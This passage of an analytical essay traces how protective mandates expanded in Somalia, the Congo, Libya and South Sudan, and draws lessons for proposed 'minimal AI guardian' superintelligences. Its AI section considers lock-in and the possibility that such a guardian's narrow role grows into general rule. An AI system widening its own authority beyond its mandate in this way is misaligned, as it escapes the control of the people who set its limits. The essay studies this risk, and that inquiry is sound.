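# How limited protective mandates expand, with lessons from peacekeeping for minimal AI guardians

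## What is a limited protective mandate, and what would a minimal AI guardian be?

A limited protective mandate authorises its holder to protect people from stated harms, but not to govern them. Soldiers who guard food convoys during a famine have such a mandate. They keep gunmen away from the trucks, and their job ends once the food has arrived. Soldiers who run a country's courts are governing, because they decide who owns a house, who goes to prison and whose law applies.

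International missions have nonetheless started near the first job and moved towards the second. In Somalia in the winter of 1992–93, a US-led force seized weapons only as needed to protect relief convoys, according to the official history published by the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. By the end of September 1993, President Clinton had ordered $25 million in military goods and services for a Somali police force, and another $6 million was to go to the judicial system.

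We need some terms to discuss how a mission moves from one job to the other, and whether a very powerful artificial intelligence built only to prevent catastrophes would do the same. Most of these terms come from United Nations peacekeeping.

### Who writes a mandate, and what it permits

The UN Charter does not mention peacekeeping. It gives primary responsibility for international peace to the Security Council, a body of fifteen states, five of them permanent members with a veto. The Council creates missions under that responsibility, according to UN Peacekeeping, the organisation's own guide to its missions. Security Council Report (2019), an independent monitor of the Council's work, notes that the Council writes most mandates, though the General Assembly has also issued some. It describes a mandate as, among other things, "a de facto contract with the host government". On this view,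 a mission that grows changes the fairly specific terms the host agreed to.

A mandate lists a peacekeeping mission's tasks. The United Nations' pre-deployment lesson *Implementing Security Council Mandates* (2025) describes it as the legal basis for what peacekeepers do from start-up to drawdown. A mandate usually has an end date. The March 1993 mandate for the UN mission in Somalia, for example, ran until 31 October of that year. To extend a mission, the Security Council has to vote again, and it can then add, drop or reword tasks. Paddon Rhoads (2025) reports in *The Future of Protection in UN Peace Operations* that renewals increasingly lack unanimity, and that Russia and China have abstained from some of them, arguing that peacekeepers infringe on state sovereignty.

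Peacekeeping missions traditionally follow three principles: consent of the parties, impartiality, and no use of force except in self-defence or defence of the mandate.

Consent means that the main parties to a conflict accept the mission's presence. Without it, according to UN Peacekeeping's *Principles of peacekeeping*, a mission "risks becoming a party to the conflict". A party can also withdraw its consent. In June 2023 Mali's transitional government insisted that the UN mission there leave, the Council complied, and the last of the mission's 12,000 personnel went home on 31 December. Impartiality means dealing even-handedly with every side. According to the United Nations' *Principles of UN Peacekeeping* (2026), the UN "does not take sides".

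The third principle is looser than it sounds. Because it lets soldiers use force to defend their mandate as well as themselves, each task added to the mandate gives them new occasions to use force, even though the principle itself hasn't changed. A rule that allowed force only in self-defence would set the same limit whatever their tasks were.

Chapter VII of the Charter goes further by letting the Council authorise force without the host state's consent. In recent years the Council has regularly invoked it when sending missions to volatile places where the state cannot keep order. It does so partly for the legal basis and partly, according to UN Peacekeeping, to show political resolve. The Council can also invoke Chapter VII for only part of a mandate, as it did for a single paragraph of the 1999 mandate for Sierra Leone.

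That paragraph was the first to authorise what the UN calls the protection of civilians, which means defending ordinary people from physical violence, by force if necessary. Earlier peacekeepers had mostly watched ceasefires and stood between armies, and had failed to prevent mass killing in Rwanda and in the so-called safe areas of the former Yugoslavia. Sixteen missions have now had this task. The UN's definition covers efforts to "prevent, deter or respond to threats of physical violence against civilians" and leaves the primary responsibility with the host state. Gilder (2023) observes in *The UN and the Protection of Civilians* that this wording allows peacekeepers to use force but does not require them to.

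Transitional administration, the temporary government of a territory by an international body, is at the far end of the scale. The body has executive authority, meaning that it makes and enforces binding decisions, whereas an ordinary mission advises or monitors. From 1999, UN officials in Kosovo and East Timor issued laws and appointed judges. A transitional administration does not have to result from an expanding mandate, since the Council can grant the power to govern at the outset, as it did in both places. Missions that acquire some of these powers later are harder cases.

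### "Mission creep" and a neutral scheme

The expansion of a limited mandate is usually called "mission creep", a term that came into print through reporting on Somalia. On 12 February 1993 the journalist Christopher Burns reported that the American-led force there had "unofficially widened its role" to rebuilding houses, digging wells and creating police forces, and that officials called this "mission creep". The Week's *5 signs your 'limited' Iraq intervention is spiraling out of control* identifies his report as the term's first appearance in the English-language press, and the entry *mission creep* in Word Spy, a dictionary of new words, lists it as the earliest citation. Some accounts credit a Washington Post column by Jim Hoagland, but that appeared two months later.

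The phrase "mission creep" has two faults as a tool of analysis. The first is that it is an accusation. The diplomat Richard Holbrooke, recalling debates inside the Clinton administration, complained that nobody ever clearly defined the term and that people "used [it] only to kill someone else's proposal", as quoted in The Week. The official history from the Joint Chiefs of Staff has an example. In September 1993 General Joseph Hoar, the American commander for the region, warned of "additional mission creep" while arguing against an ambassador's plan for a major sweep through Mogadishu. Hoar had good reasons for opposing the plan, which the history sets out, but calling it mission creep was not one of them.

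The term "mission creep" is also vague, because it doesn't distinguish the parts of a mission that expanded from those that held firm. A later US Department of Defense study of the operation also has a passage headed "Mission Creep", but it presents the American-led force as a model of restraint, with a mission "clearly defined, limited in scope and duration, and attainable". Burns was writing about the same soldiers, and both descriptions are accurate but incomplete. The force took on work involving wells and police, but it refused to disarm the factions by force, take sides in the civil war or move into the north of the country.

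In 1998 Adam Siegel, a military analyst, proposed four categories to clarify the term "mission creep", which The Week summarises. In "task accretion" a force takes on jobs that it needs for its original goal. In "mission shift" it adopts jobs that widen the mission. "Mission transition" is an unclear or unstated move to new goals, and "mission leap" is an open decision to adopt them. These categories are helpful, but they don't separate what has grown from whether anyone decided that it should. They also barely cover a mission that keeps the same tasks but stays ten years longer. Some officials would deliberately exclude such a case. In 2014 the Pentagon's spokesman, John Kirby, said that mission creep had nothing to do with numbers of troops, timelines or intensity, only with "the mission itself". That definition may suit a planner, but people who live under a mission will notice if it doubles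 in size or never leaves.

A more neutral term is mandate expansion, which covers growth in any of five dimensions:

1. Tasks, or the jobs a mission does. Digging wells was a new task for a force that had come to guard food.
2. Means, or the force, surveillance and money it can use. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo the Council told peacekeepers in 2005 to use cordon-and-search tactics to prevent attacks, and in 2013 a new brigade arrived with the specific purpose of neutralising armed groups, as Gilder recounts. The aim, protecting civilians, was the same throughout.
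3. Territory. The American-led force stayed out of northern Somalia; the mandate of the UN mission that replaced it covered the whole country.
4. Duration. In May 1993 American plans had a combat reserve leaving Somalia over the summer. In August the defence secretary, Les Aspin, said that it would stay until the capital was quiet, the factions had surrendered their heavy weapons and a national police force was at work.
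5. Authority, or the power to make decisions that bind other people. An officer who trains the local police is advising them. An officer who arrests suspects and holds them for trial has begun, in a small way, to govern.

Growth in any of these can be formal or de facto. Formal expansion is written into a new resolution, treaty or rule, as with the Congo brigade. De facto expansion, which is what Burns meant by "unofficially", is growth in what a mission does while its written mandate stays the same. The difference matters mainly for accountability. A formal expansion has identifiable authors and a vote that could have failed. De facto expansion may have neither, and by the time anyone objects, people may already depend on the wells. Classifying an expansion this way doesn't show whether it was wise, because a vote can approve a bad expansion and some informal growth is harmless or plainly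 good.

### Stopping acts and securing outcomes

A mandate's wording also affects how far it can expand. A mandate can be act-based, meaning an instruction to stop listed acts, or outcome-based, meaning an instruction to secure a state of affairs.

The 1999 mandate for Sierra Leone is a clear example of the act-based kind. The Council authorised peacekeepers "to afford protection to civilians under imminent threat of physical violence", within their capabilities and in the areas where they had deployed. A soldier on patrol can usually tell whether somebody nearby is about to attack a civilian, and if nobody is, the clause requires nothing further.

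In March 1993, by contrast, the Security Council made the UN commander in Somalia responsible for the "consolidation, expansion, and maintenance of a secure environment throughout Somalia". No list of tasks could cover everything this might require. A secure environment plausibly depends on disarming militias, having police to replace them, and having courts to try the people the police arrest. A commander who takes up any of these tasks can honestly say that it is needed to fulfil the mandate. The mission can therefore grow a great deal in tasks and authority without anyone exceeding instructions, and it has no obvious stopping point.

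The record in Sierra Leone is a reason to be cautious about listing acts in every protective mandate. According to Gilder, the troops there read their powers narrowly, returning fire in self-defence but feeling no obligation to rescue peacekeepers from other countries, let alone civilians. Under a mandate that permits them to stop an attack in progress, soldiers also have little reason to prevent the next one.

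The Council has since dropped "imminent" from the mandates of most of its larger missions, so that peacekeepers can act before an attack is close. From 2010, UN officials also used a three-tier concept of protection: dialogue, physical protection, and building a "protective environment" by, for example, training institutions and promoting the rule of law. Because a protective environment is a state of affairs, the task that began as the clearest act-based mandate in peacekeeping has become partly outcome-based. This change was made formally, although some of the rules came from officials rather than the Council.

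Researchers disagree about whether this was a mistake. Gilder argues that the UN now defines protection too broadly, that missions can no longer tell what they must do, and that the UN should separate a narrow minimum obligation from everything else. Paddon Rhoads is more favourable and cites a large body of research in which the presence of peacekeepers is associated with less violence against civilians. However, much of that research concerns the numbers, quality and patrols of military personnel, so it is good evidence for physical protection but weaker evidence for the wider programme.

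### The minimal AI guardian

A minimal AI guardian is a proposed powerful AI whose only job is to prevent specified catastrophes. Nobody has built one, and the proposals assume artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning an AI far more capable than any human at nearly all tasks. Eric Neyman's *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (2025) describes a version that would stop invasions, large-scale bioterrorism and the building of dangerous rivals to itself, but leave ordinary crime to governments. The name comes from the "night-watchman state" of political theory, a government that protects people from violence and theft and does almost nothing else. The philosopher Robert Nozick popularised the idea.

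Its advocates want it narrow because they fear both catastrophe and lock-in, a decision or arrangement that later generations cannot in practice undo. Neyman reasons that if powerful AI is widely available, small groups could use it to make biological weapons; if a few actors control it, a state that is falling behind might start a nuclear war before its rival gains a decisive advantage. Preventing such catastrophes seems to require a very strong guardian, but one that strong could also become a permanent ruler, or permanently fix one set of values or one form of government. A narrow remit is supposed to deal with this second danger by having the guardian keep the peace and leaving people to decide the rest in their own time.

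Neyman's intuition is that such a system need not lock much in, because its role is so limited. Forethought is more wary. *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes guardians for future settlements in space, but concedes that installing them would itself be a lock-in event. If their code were too expansive, it might close off moral and social progress, and if it were too minimal, rogue actors would find a way around it. Forethought would probably oppose the whole idea without strong guarantees that the guardians would enforce only the narrow code. If a narrow guardian's role tended to grow, as some peacekeepers' roles have, the main reason for thinking it safe would be gone.

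The analogy between peacekeepers and such a system has to be tested before anyone relies on it. Peacekeepers are usually weak. They depend on governments for troops and money, and a determined host government can make them leave, as Mali did. That weakness has limited them, and a guardian more powerful than every government would not share it. But an AI need not have a general's pride or a frightened soldier's reflexes, and its designers might be able to fix its instructions more firmly than the Security Council can fix any mission's.

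One reader who commented on Neyman's essay made much the same comparison, likening the proposal to the United States acting as world policeman while promising to respect other countries' sovereignty. The reader suggested that an AI might add more credible commitments, an impartial judge, and an enforcer that would not use its surveillance for other purposes, and found the third most promising. On the first two, the reader argued that states can already bind themselves quite strongly and find reasonably impartial judges, but have mostly preferred not to. If that is right, some of the trouble with protective mandates lies with the sponsors, the states that create and direct a mission, who would also sponsor an AI guardian.

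## How do success and emergencies enlarge a protective mandate?

Somalia is the clearest example of sponsors enlarging a protective mandate, because the Security Council put nearly every step in writing. In April 1992 it agreed to send 50 unarmed observers. By June 1993 it was calling for a force of 28,000 to disarm the whole country and arrest the people who had attacked the mission. The last troops had left by March 1995.

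Success and emergencies each explain part of this growth. Once soldiers had got food past the gunmen, the gunmen became the next problem, and leaving began to look like a waste of what the mission had achieved. When gunmen then attacked the mission, protecting itself became another task, which displaced most of the others for four months.

### Somalia, 1992: a small mission fails

Somalia's president, Siad Barre, fell from power in January 1991, and rival factions went to war over the capital, Mogadishu. One supported the interim president, Ali Mahdi Mohamed, and another supported General Mohamed Farah Aidid. War and drought caused famine. According to UN Peacekeeping, perhaps 300,000 people died from November 1991 onwards, and at least 1.5 million more were in immediate danger.

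In resolution 751 the Council created the United Nations Operation in Somalia (UNOSOM I). Its observers were to watch a ceasefire in Mogadishu, and its guards were to escort food from the port and airport to distribution centres in and around the city. This was about as limited as a protective mandate can be, and it depended on the consent of the factions that controlled the streets. The two main factions took until August to accept 500 guards, and the first of these, from Pakistan, arrived in mid-September. By then the Council had approved a total of 4,219 troops. According to UN Peacekeeping, UNOSOM I peaked in February 1993 at 893 troops and support personnel and 54 observers.

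Gunmen fired on the Pakistani soldiers and took their vehicles and weapons. They shelled relief ships and extorted cash from aid agencies. By some estimates as many as 3,000 people a day were starving to death while the warehouses stayed full.

On 29 November Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali gave the Council five options. It could continue the existing mandate, or abandon military protection and leave the aid agencies to negotiate with clan leaders themselves. He thought neither would be enough. The other three involved more force: a show of strength in Mogadishu, a countrywide operation by a group of states, or a countrywide operation under UN command. The UN did not have the staff to command such a large operation, and the United States had offered to lead. Boutros-Ghali asked that the operation be precisely defined and limited in time, whoever ran it.

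The first enlargement therefore came from failure. The task was still to get food to hungry people, but the Council was now willing to send an army to do it. A mission can grow because it is doing badly as well as because it is doing well, so growth is harder to avoid than it would be if only success caused it.

### The relief force succeeds

On 3 December 1992 the Security Council voted unanimously for what became the Unified Task Force, or UNITAF. *United Nations Security Council Resolution 794* (1992) authorised force only to establish "a secure environment for humanitarian relief operations". In the preamble, however, the Council also said it was determined to restore peace, stability and law and order to help bring about a political settlement. That sentence gave UNITAF no extra powers, but it recorded a wider aim before any marines landed. The Council also asked to receive, within fifteen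 days, a plan for what UNOSOM would do after the American-led force left.

UNITAF began landing on 9 December. Human Rights Watch (1994), which sent researchers to Somalia twice in 1993, reports that the force originally had some 24,000 American troops and 13,000 from other countries. The port of Mogadishu reopened. Most of the looting and protection rackets stopped wherever UNITAF had troops, and within weeks food was reaching almost every part of southern and central Somalia without interference.

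The number of lives this saved is uncertain. UN Peacekeeping credits the whole humanitarian effort, of which UNITAF was one part, with saving at least a quarter of a million. Human Rights Watch points out that reports of looting may have been exaggerated. It adds that aid and a good harvest had improved food supplies before the troops came, though the famine was not yet under control and death rates in the worst areas were still high. UNITAF alone may have saved far fewer people than the UN's total. This uncertainty hardly affected the growth of the mandate, because the governments that would decide what came next believed that force had worked.

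The operation also had harmful effects that a count of food deliveries would miss. Hundreds of militiamen left Mogadishu for other towns, taking their armed vehicles with them. In the ten days between the marines' arrival in the capital and their arrival in Baidoa, gunmen launched a wave of attacks, and in Kismayo they assassinated dozens of people before UNITAF got there. Securing one place had pushed some of the violence into another, which gave the force a reason to go there too.

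### Why success led to a larger mandate

On 3 March 1993 Boutros-Ghali reported that UNITAF had improved security and relief, but that Somalia still had no working government, organised civilian police or disciplined army. UNITAF covered only about 40 per cent of the country. He therefore recommended that its successor, UNOSOM II, have powers under Chapter VII and complete "through disarmament and reconciliation" the work that UNITAF had begun.

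The Council unanimously adopted *Security Council resolution 814* on 26 March 1993. It extended the mission to the whole of Somalia, stressed the "crucial importance" of disarmament, and asked the UN to help re-establish the police, regional institutions and civil administration. Under the plan it approved, soldiers were to seize small arms from all unauthorised armed groups and confiscate or destroy the weapons of factions that missed the timetable.

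The UN Security Council's *Provisional Verbatim Record of the Three Thousand One Hundred and Eighty-Eighth Meeting* (1993) shows how success became an argument for doing more. The delegates for Morocco and Spain praised UNITAF and then warned that the progress could be reversed. The French delegate wanted a cautious handover so that the gains would last. Spain's delegate, Mr Pedauye, gave the fullest argument. He said the UN could not limit itself to delivering aid, because a vicious circle kept the aid from getting through. Breaking the circle required national reconciliation and reconstruction, which required security everywhere, and that meant disarming the factions.

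The soldiers guarding the food would eventually leave, and the gunmen would still be armed. Each step in Pedauye's reasoning makes sense given the one before and deals with a real cause of hunger. But a famine in a collapsed state has many causes, and once a mission has removed one, its staff and sponsors can clearly see the next.

The worry about waste was partly sound, because looting and hunger might return and another mission might prevent that. The money UNITAF had already spent and the lives it had already saved were not reasons to stay, since the Council's next decision could not change them. The risk of renewed looting and hunger justified UNOSOM II only if the mission had a fair chance of doing its much harder job. The American ambassador, Madeleine Albright, admitted that the Council was proceeding "with few lessons and no models to guide our path".

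UNOSOM II had a larger task than UNITAF and fewer troops. UNITAF had used about 37,000 troops in two-fifths of Somalia and had refused to disarm the factions by force. UNOSOM II was to disarm them across the whole country with 28,000 troops, 8,000 of them for logistics. The United States also promised a quick reaction force, and the plan included a large civilian staff of about 2,800.

The enlargement had other causes besides UNITAF's success. Boutros-Ghali had wanted more from the start. On 19 December 1992, ten days after the first landing, he advised the Council to postpone the handover until there was a ceasefire, control of heavy weapons, disarmament of the gangs and a new police force. Somalia's lack of a government would have been a problem even if UNITAF had done badly. The factions had also agreed in January to give up their weapons, so UNOSOM II could present disarmament as carrying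 out a Somali agreement, even though the factions missed the February deadline for reporting their weapons. UNITAF's success gave confidence to governments that had been reluctant to send 500 guards the year before, and they now voted to rebuild a state.

The Council expanded the mandate deliberately in this vote. Albright described the aim as "nothing less than the restoration of an entire country", and the Chinese delegate, who called UNOSOM II the first operation of its kind in UN peacekeeping, asked that it not become a precedent. "Mission creep" got its name in February 1993 from unofficial work on wells and police forces, but that work was small compared with what the Council openly approved six weeks later.

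### The attack of 5 June 1993

UNOSOM II took over in early May. Aidid had signed the disarmament agreements but would not help carry them out, and tension rose as the UN tried to collect weapons. On 5 June militiamen attacked Pakistani peacekeepers across south Mogadishu and killed 24 of them. UN Peacekeeping counts 25 killed and 54 wounded. Twelve of the soldiers had been helping unload food at a feeding station, according to Jonathan Howe, the retired American admiral who headed the mission.

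The UN Security Council responded the next day. In *Resolution 837* (1993), it condemned the attacks as "unprovoked" and asked governments to send tanks and attack helicopters. It stressed the need to neutralise radio stations that were inciting violence against the mission. It also reaffirmed that the Secretary-General could take "all necessary measures" against those responsible, including arresting and detaining them for trial and punishment, in order "to establish the effective authority of UNOSOM II throughout Somalia".

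The Council used the word "reaffirms", which presented these powers as old ones. That is legally defensible, because the plan behind resolution 814 already allowed the force to neutralise armed groups that attacked UN personnel, until a Somali police force could take over. Security Council Report, in *S/RES/837*, calls the decision an "extended application of the mandate", which seems more accurate. Shooting back at an ambush protects a convoy, but finding out who ordered the ambush, searching a city for him and holding him for trial is police work, which in Mogadishu required something close to a war.

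The Council authorised arrests for the attack in the same resolution that requested an inquiry into it. UNOSOM II blamed Aidid at once. On 12 June it began air and ground attacks on his faction's weapons stores and took over Radio Mogadishu. On 17 June Howe ordered the force commander to detain Aidid. Howe also offered a $25,000 reward for information leading to his capture. The mission's internal report, which found evidence that Aidid was responsible, arrived only in mid-August.

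The mission was soon doing serious harm to the people it had come to protect. On 13 June Pakistani troops fired on a crowd and killed at least ten people, including women and children. On 12 July American helicopters fired missiles, without warning, at a building that the UN described as one of Aidid's command centres. UNOSOM II first put the death toll at thirteen, but the International Committee of the Red Cross later verified at least 54 deaths. Human Rights Watch quotes an unpublished report by the mission's justice division, whose lawyers predicted that some would call such an attack "nothing less than murder committed in the name of the United Nations". The mission also detained several hundred Somalis, some of them in secret places and without access to lawyers. Nobody had settled what law applied to the detainees or which court would try them.

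Meanwhile, UNOSOM II made less progress on the work the Council had created it to do. Human Rights Watch reported that virtually all its efforts to set up councils, courts and police stopped after 5 June. UN Peacekeeping's account says some of this work continued, including a peace conference at Kismayo that ended in August with an agreement among more than 20 clans. Both may be right, since conditions were much worse in Mogadishu than in the regions. Human Rights Watch also concluded that military priorities now governed the mission's policy.

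The case for responding to an attack like this is strong. If a faction can kill two dozen peacekeepers with impunity, other factions will notice, and governments will stop lending soldiers. A mission that can't protect its own troops won't be able to protect anyone else for long. But the Council had more than one way to respond. In letters to Boutros-Ghali on 15 June and 15 July, Africa Watch, the Africa division of Human Rights Watch, called for an independent commission of inquiry and vigorous negotiation, and suggested moving the Pakistani troops out of Mogadishu. Nobody knows whether this would have worked in June, but the UN did turn to an inquiry and talks in the autumn, after several hundred more deaths.

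The United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1994) contains the findings of the official inquiry into how the emergency began. The three commissioners, from Zambia, Ghana and Finland, concluded that Aidid's faction had organised the attacks, but that political errors by the UN had provoked them. In one case, UN officials had manoeuvred to replace Aidid as chairman of a regional political conference, after which his radio station turned fiercely against them. The UN was at first so nervous about the findings that ambassadors on the Council had to read the report in a closed room, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *A Red-Faced United Nations Keeps Lid on Somalia Report*.

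On this account, UNITAF's success helped cause the emergency. It led the Council to adopt a mandate for disarming factions and reshaping politics, which threatened Aidid in a way that food convoys had not. The comparison with UNITAF is imperfect, because UNITAF was also larger and better armed, which may be why Aidid held back. But UNOSOM II had both the more threatening job and the smaller force, and the commissioners called its mandate "too pretentious" for the means and will behind it.

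### The October battle and the retreat

In August the United States sent Rangers, elite soldiers who were not under UN command, to join the hunt for Aidid. On 3 October they raided a crowded part of south Mogadishu to capture his aides. They took 24 prisoners, but militiamen shot down two helicopters and surrounded the troops. Eighteen Americans and one Malaysian died. Television stations around the world showed crowds abusing the bodies of American soldiers. Within days President Clinton sent reinforcements and announced that all American forces would leave by 31 March 1994.

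Nobody has a firm count of the Somali dead. Eyewitnesses to the October battle reported several hundred deaths. Aidid claimed 315 killed and 812 wounded, which the Red Cross considered "plausible". Africa Watch estimated that over the whole period up to the end of October, American and UN forces had killed at least 500 to 600 Somalis, including fighters and civilians, and wounded more than 2,000. A speaker in Ireland's parliament, the Oireachtas (1993), warned that some figures were propaganda and that nobody could distinguish civilians from Aidid's active supporters.

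The mission's own losses are better documented. In mid-November UNOSOM II officials said that nearly a hundred UN and American soldiers had died, 74 of them killed since 5 June. By the end of the operation 149 military personnel had died, according to UN Peacekeeping, compared with six in UNOSOM I.

The Security Council narrowed the mandate by formal resolution, just as it had expanded it. In resolution 885, of 16 November 1993, the UN Security Council (1993) unanimously set up the commission of inquiry and asked the Secretary-General to suspend further arrests. By 17 January 1994 the UN had released the last detainees. Boutros-Ghali wanted to keep the option of disarming factions by force, but he had asked 42 governments for troops or other contributions, and by January none had agreed to send troops. In resolution 897, of 4 February, the Council accepted a mission that would rely on Somali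 co-operation and disarm only those who agreed to it.

The Council reduced the mission's means much more than its tasks. UNOSOM II was still supposed to help the political process, reorganise the police and courts, resettle refugees and supply relief throughout the country, but it lost the authority to coerce and was to shrink to 22,000 troops. In November 1994, in resolution 954, the Council set 31 March 1995 as the mission's final date. The last UN troops left on 2 March, protected by warships and soldiers from seven countries.

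In the peacekeepers' final weeks in Somalia, Aidid and Ali Mahdi agreed to share power and run the port and airport jointly. UN Peacekeeping observes that the rival factions began to work together after the Security Council had set the date for withdrawal. This is weak evidence that the mission had hindered cooperation, since the agreement also divided up valuable property that the UN was about to leave behind. Those who had feared that leaving would waste the mission's gains were partly right, because Somalia went without an effective central government for many years afterwards, but the mission had not produced one while it stayed.

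### The Congo, 1960–64: from assistance to force

Before UNOSOM II, the UN mission in the Congo had also gone from assistance to war. The Congo became independent from Belgium on 30 June 1960, and its army mutinied within a week. Belgium sent troops without the new government's permission, and the mineral-rich province of Katanga declared independence. The government asked the UN for help. In resolution 143, of 14 July, the Security Council called on Belgium to withdraw its troops and authorised military assistance to the Congolese government until its own forces could do their job.

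The Council at first kept the peacekeepers out of the quarrel over Katanga. In August, it declared in resolution 146 that the UN force had to enter the province but must not take part in any internal conflict or influence its outcome. This restriction did not last. As in Somalia, removing one cause of the trouble exposed another. Belgian combat troops left by early September, but Belgian officers and foreign mercenaries stayed to help run Katanga's army.

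The next emergency was the threat of a general civil war, not an attack on the mission. Katangese and Belgian officers killed Patrice Lumumba, the deposed prime minister, in January 1961, and the country seemed close to war when the news came out in February. In resolution 161, of 21 February, the Council urged the UN to prevent civil war, by force "if necessary, in the last resort", and called for the removal of the foreign officers and mercenaries. In resolution 169, of 24 November, it authorised force to arrest and deport them, condemned Katanga's secession, demanded that it stop, and declared support for the central government.

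Troops in the field sometimes acted ahead of these resolutions. In September 1961, ten weeks before resolution 169, UN forces in Katanga launched an operation against the foreign officers, and the local UN representative, Conor Cruise O'Brien, wrongly announced that the secession was over. The fighting went badly for the UN. Historians still dispute how much of the plan Secretary-General Dag Hammarskjöld had approved. He died in a plane crash on the way to talks with Katanga's leader, Moïse Tshombe.

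The UN's final campaign in Katanga began as self-defence. In late December 1962, after Katangese soldiers had fired on UN positions for several days, UN troops set out to restore their own freedom of movement. They continued to advance, and in early January 1963 some of them crossed a river and took the town of Jadotville before headquarters in New York expected it. Tshombe gave up the secession later that month. Resolution 169 had authorised force against foreign soldiers and mercenaries but had only demanded an end to the secession. The UN ended the secession by force in the course of protecting its troops.

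The mandate in the Congo thus expanded partly by decision and partly by accident. The Council openly chose a side, but it never quite voted for the war that followed. The mission had almost 20,000 troops at its peak, and about 250 of its members died. Unlike UNOSOM II, it achieved its enlarged aim, since Katanga was still part of the Congo when the troops left in June 1964. A partly accidental expansion can therefore still work, at least on its own terms.

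### Libya, 2011: removing the source of the threat

In Libya, the war aims changed a great deal under a mandate whose text hardly changed. Muammar Gaddafi's forces were putting down an uprising and approaching the rebel city of Benghazi. In resolution 1973, of 17 March 2011, the UN Security Council authorised states to take "all necessary measures" to protect civilians and populated areas under threat of attack. It imposed a no-fly zone and ruled out a foreign occupation force. Ten members voted in favour, and Brazil, China, Germany, India and Russia abstained. The resolution did not authorise states to change Libya's government.

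French aircraft struck Gaddafi's forces outside Benghazi two days later, and NATO took over command at the end of the month. The bombing lasted seven months. Rebels took Tripoli in August and captured and killed Gaddafi on 20 October. NATO ended its operation on 31 October.

Supporters of the longer campaign argued that protecting civilians required removing the source of the threat. The resolution covered the whole country, and Gaddafi's forces kept shelling Misrata for weeks after the relief of Benghazi. If aircraft destroyed a column of tanks, his government could send another. Foreign forces would have to patrol Libya's skies for as long as Gaddafi chose to threaten its towns, or remove him from power. Supporters therefore saw regime change as the quickest way to do what the Council had asked. In April 2011 Barack Obama, David Cameron and Nicolas Sarkozy made a version of this argument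 in a joint newspaper article. They wrote that their mandate was not to remove Gaddafi by force, but that they could not imagine a future for Libya with him in power, and that NATO must continue its operations while he remained.

The argument has some force, because a narrower mandate would have had to last longer. After 1991, the United States and Britain patrolled no-fly zones over Iraq for twelve years without removing the government that made them necessary.

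But if this argument is sound, almost any mandate to protect people from violence could become a mandate to replace whoever is responsible for the violence. The states that abstained had not agreed to that, and South Africa, which had voted in favour, also complained that NATO had gone too far. The argument should also apply to every source of danger, but NATO did not go to war with the rebels when their fighters drove the inhabitants of Tawergha, a town associated with Gaddafi's side, from their homes in August 2011. A force that removes one party to a civil war has in practice chosen the other, and civilians on the losing side still need protection.

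*Libya: Examination of intervention and collapse and the UK's future policy options*, a September 2016 report by the British House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee, found that the British government had failed to see that the threat to civilians was overstated and that the rebels included a significant Islamist element. Gaddafi's threats were violent, but his forces had retaken other towns without massacring the inhabitants. The committee concluded that if the purpose was to save Benghazi, the coalition had achieved it in less than 24 hours. Britain could then have paused and pursued a political settlement. Instead, by the summer of 2011 a limited intervention "had drifted into an opportunist policy of regime change", with no strategy for what would come after Gaddafi. The committee linked that failure to the collapse that followed: militia fighting, widespread abuses, the spread of Gaddafi's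 weapons across the region, and the growth of Islamic State in Libya.

The Foreign Office replied that Gaddafi was unpredictable and had the means and motive to carry out his threats. This seems a fair answer about March 2011, when ministers had days to decide and a mistake might have led to thousands of deaths. It is a weaker answer about the months that followed. By April Benghazi was no longer in immediate danger, and the African Union had proposed a ceasefire and talks. Gaddafi said he accepted the plan, but the rebels rejected it because it left him in power. A settlement might well have failed. But the governments bombing Libya had a good deal of influence over the rebels and had already said publicly that Gaddafi must go.

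Three heads of government openly decided on this expansion, but the Security Council did not, so it was de facto in the terms used here. General David Richards, a former head of the British armed forces, told the committee that protecting civilians had turned into regime change almost inevitably as the campaign gathered momentum. Yet Cameron had assured Parliament on 21 March that the aim was not regime change, and less than four weeks later he and two other leaders signed an article that made Gaddafi's departure a condition for ending the operation. "Drift" better describes the planning for Libya after Gaddafi, about which nobody seems to have decided much.

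In October 2011, Russia and China vetoed a draft Security Council resolution condemning the Syrian government's violence against protesters. The draft did not authorise force, but Russia's ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, told the Council that it could not consider Syria apart from what had happened in Libya.

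## How do the people under protection draw a mission into governing them?

In Somalia, the Congo and Libya, governments, generals and UN officials enlarged the missions, but in South Sudan civilians seeking protection did. In December 2013 they climbed the fences of UN bases to escape men who were killing them, and the peacekeepers inside had a mandate to protect them. Within a year the peacekeepers were searching the new settlements for weapons, patrolling them and locking up some residents without trial.

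### The gates in Juba

South Sudan became independent in July 2011, and the Security Council created the UN Mission in South Sudan (UNMISS) to keep the peace and help the new state govern itself. Civilians soon began to take refuge at its bases when fighting broke out nearby. In the Humanitarian Practice Network's *Protection of Civilians sites*, Damian Lilly, who advised UNMISS on protection until March 2014, counts twelve such episodes involving more than 12,000 people in the thirteen months before the civil war. In April 2013 UNMISS issued guidelines that treated shelter on its bases as a last resort. The mission would meet people's basic needs, preferably for no more than 72 hours, and then aid agencies would take over.

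On 15 December 2013, fighting began in Juba, South Sudan's capital, between soldiers loyal to President Salva Kiir and those loyal to his former deputy, Riek Machar. Government forces targeted the Nuer, Machar's ethnic group, and the next day crowds rushed to the UN base in the Tongping district. In *Lessons Learned from South Sudan Protection of Civilian Sites 2013–2016*, which draws on more than a hundred interviews, Arensen (2016) reports that soldiers opened the gates before the head of the mission, Hilde Johnson, ordered it. The crowd would otherwise have broken the gates down. Her deputy, Toby Lanzer, said that most people were jumping over the fence anyway, and that "opening the gates" really meant being willing to accept responsibility for them.

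About 30,000 people entered the two bases in Juba. As the war spread, about 20,000 went to the base at Bor, 26,000 to Malakal and 8,000 to Bentiu. UNMISS had made contingency plans for 500. Johnson expected the crisis to last perhaps two or three weeks, but the number of people in the bases kept growing for more than three years. It reached 201,911 in August 2015, with 121,194 in Bentiu alone. UNMISS (2017) counted 224,020 in January 2017, and UNHCR (2017), the UN's refugee agency, reported 230,482 in May, when about 2 million people were displaced within the country.

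### From shelter to detention

According to Lilly, UNMISS proposed the name "protection of civilians sites" because it was resisting the creation of camps on its bases. But people were sleeping among its offices and workshops, so its security staff picked out areas and tried to fence them off. Johnson told Arensen that this was meant to protect UN staff and property. Most aid agencies had evacuated their people, so peacekeepers handed out food and built latrines.

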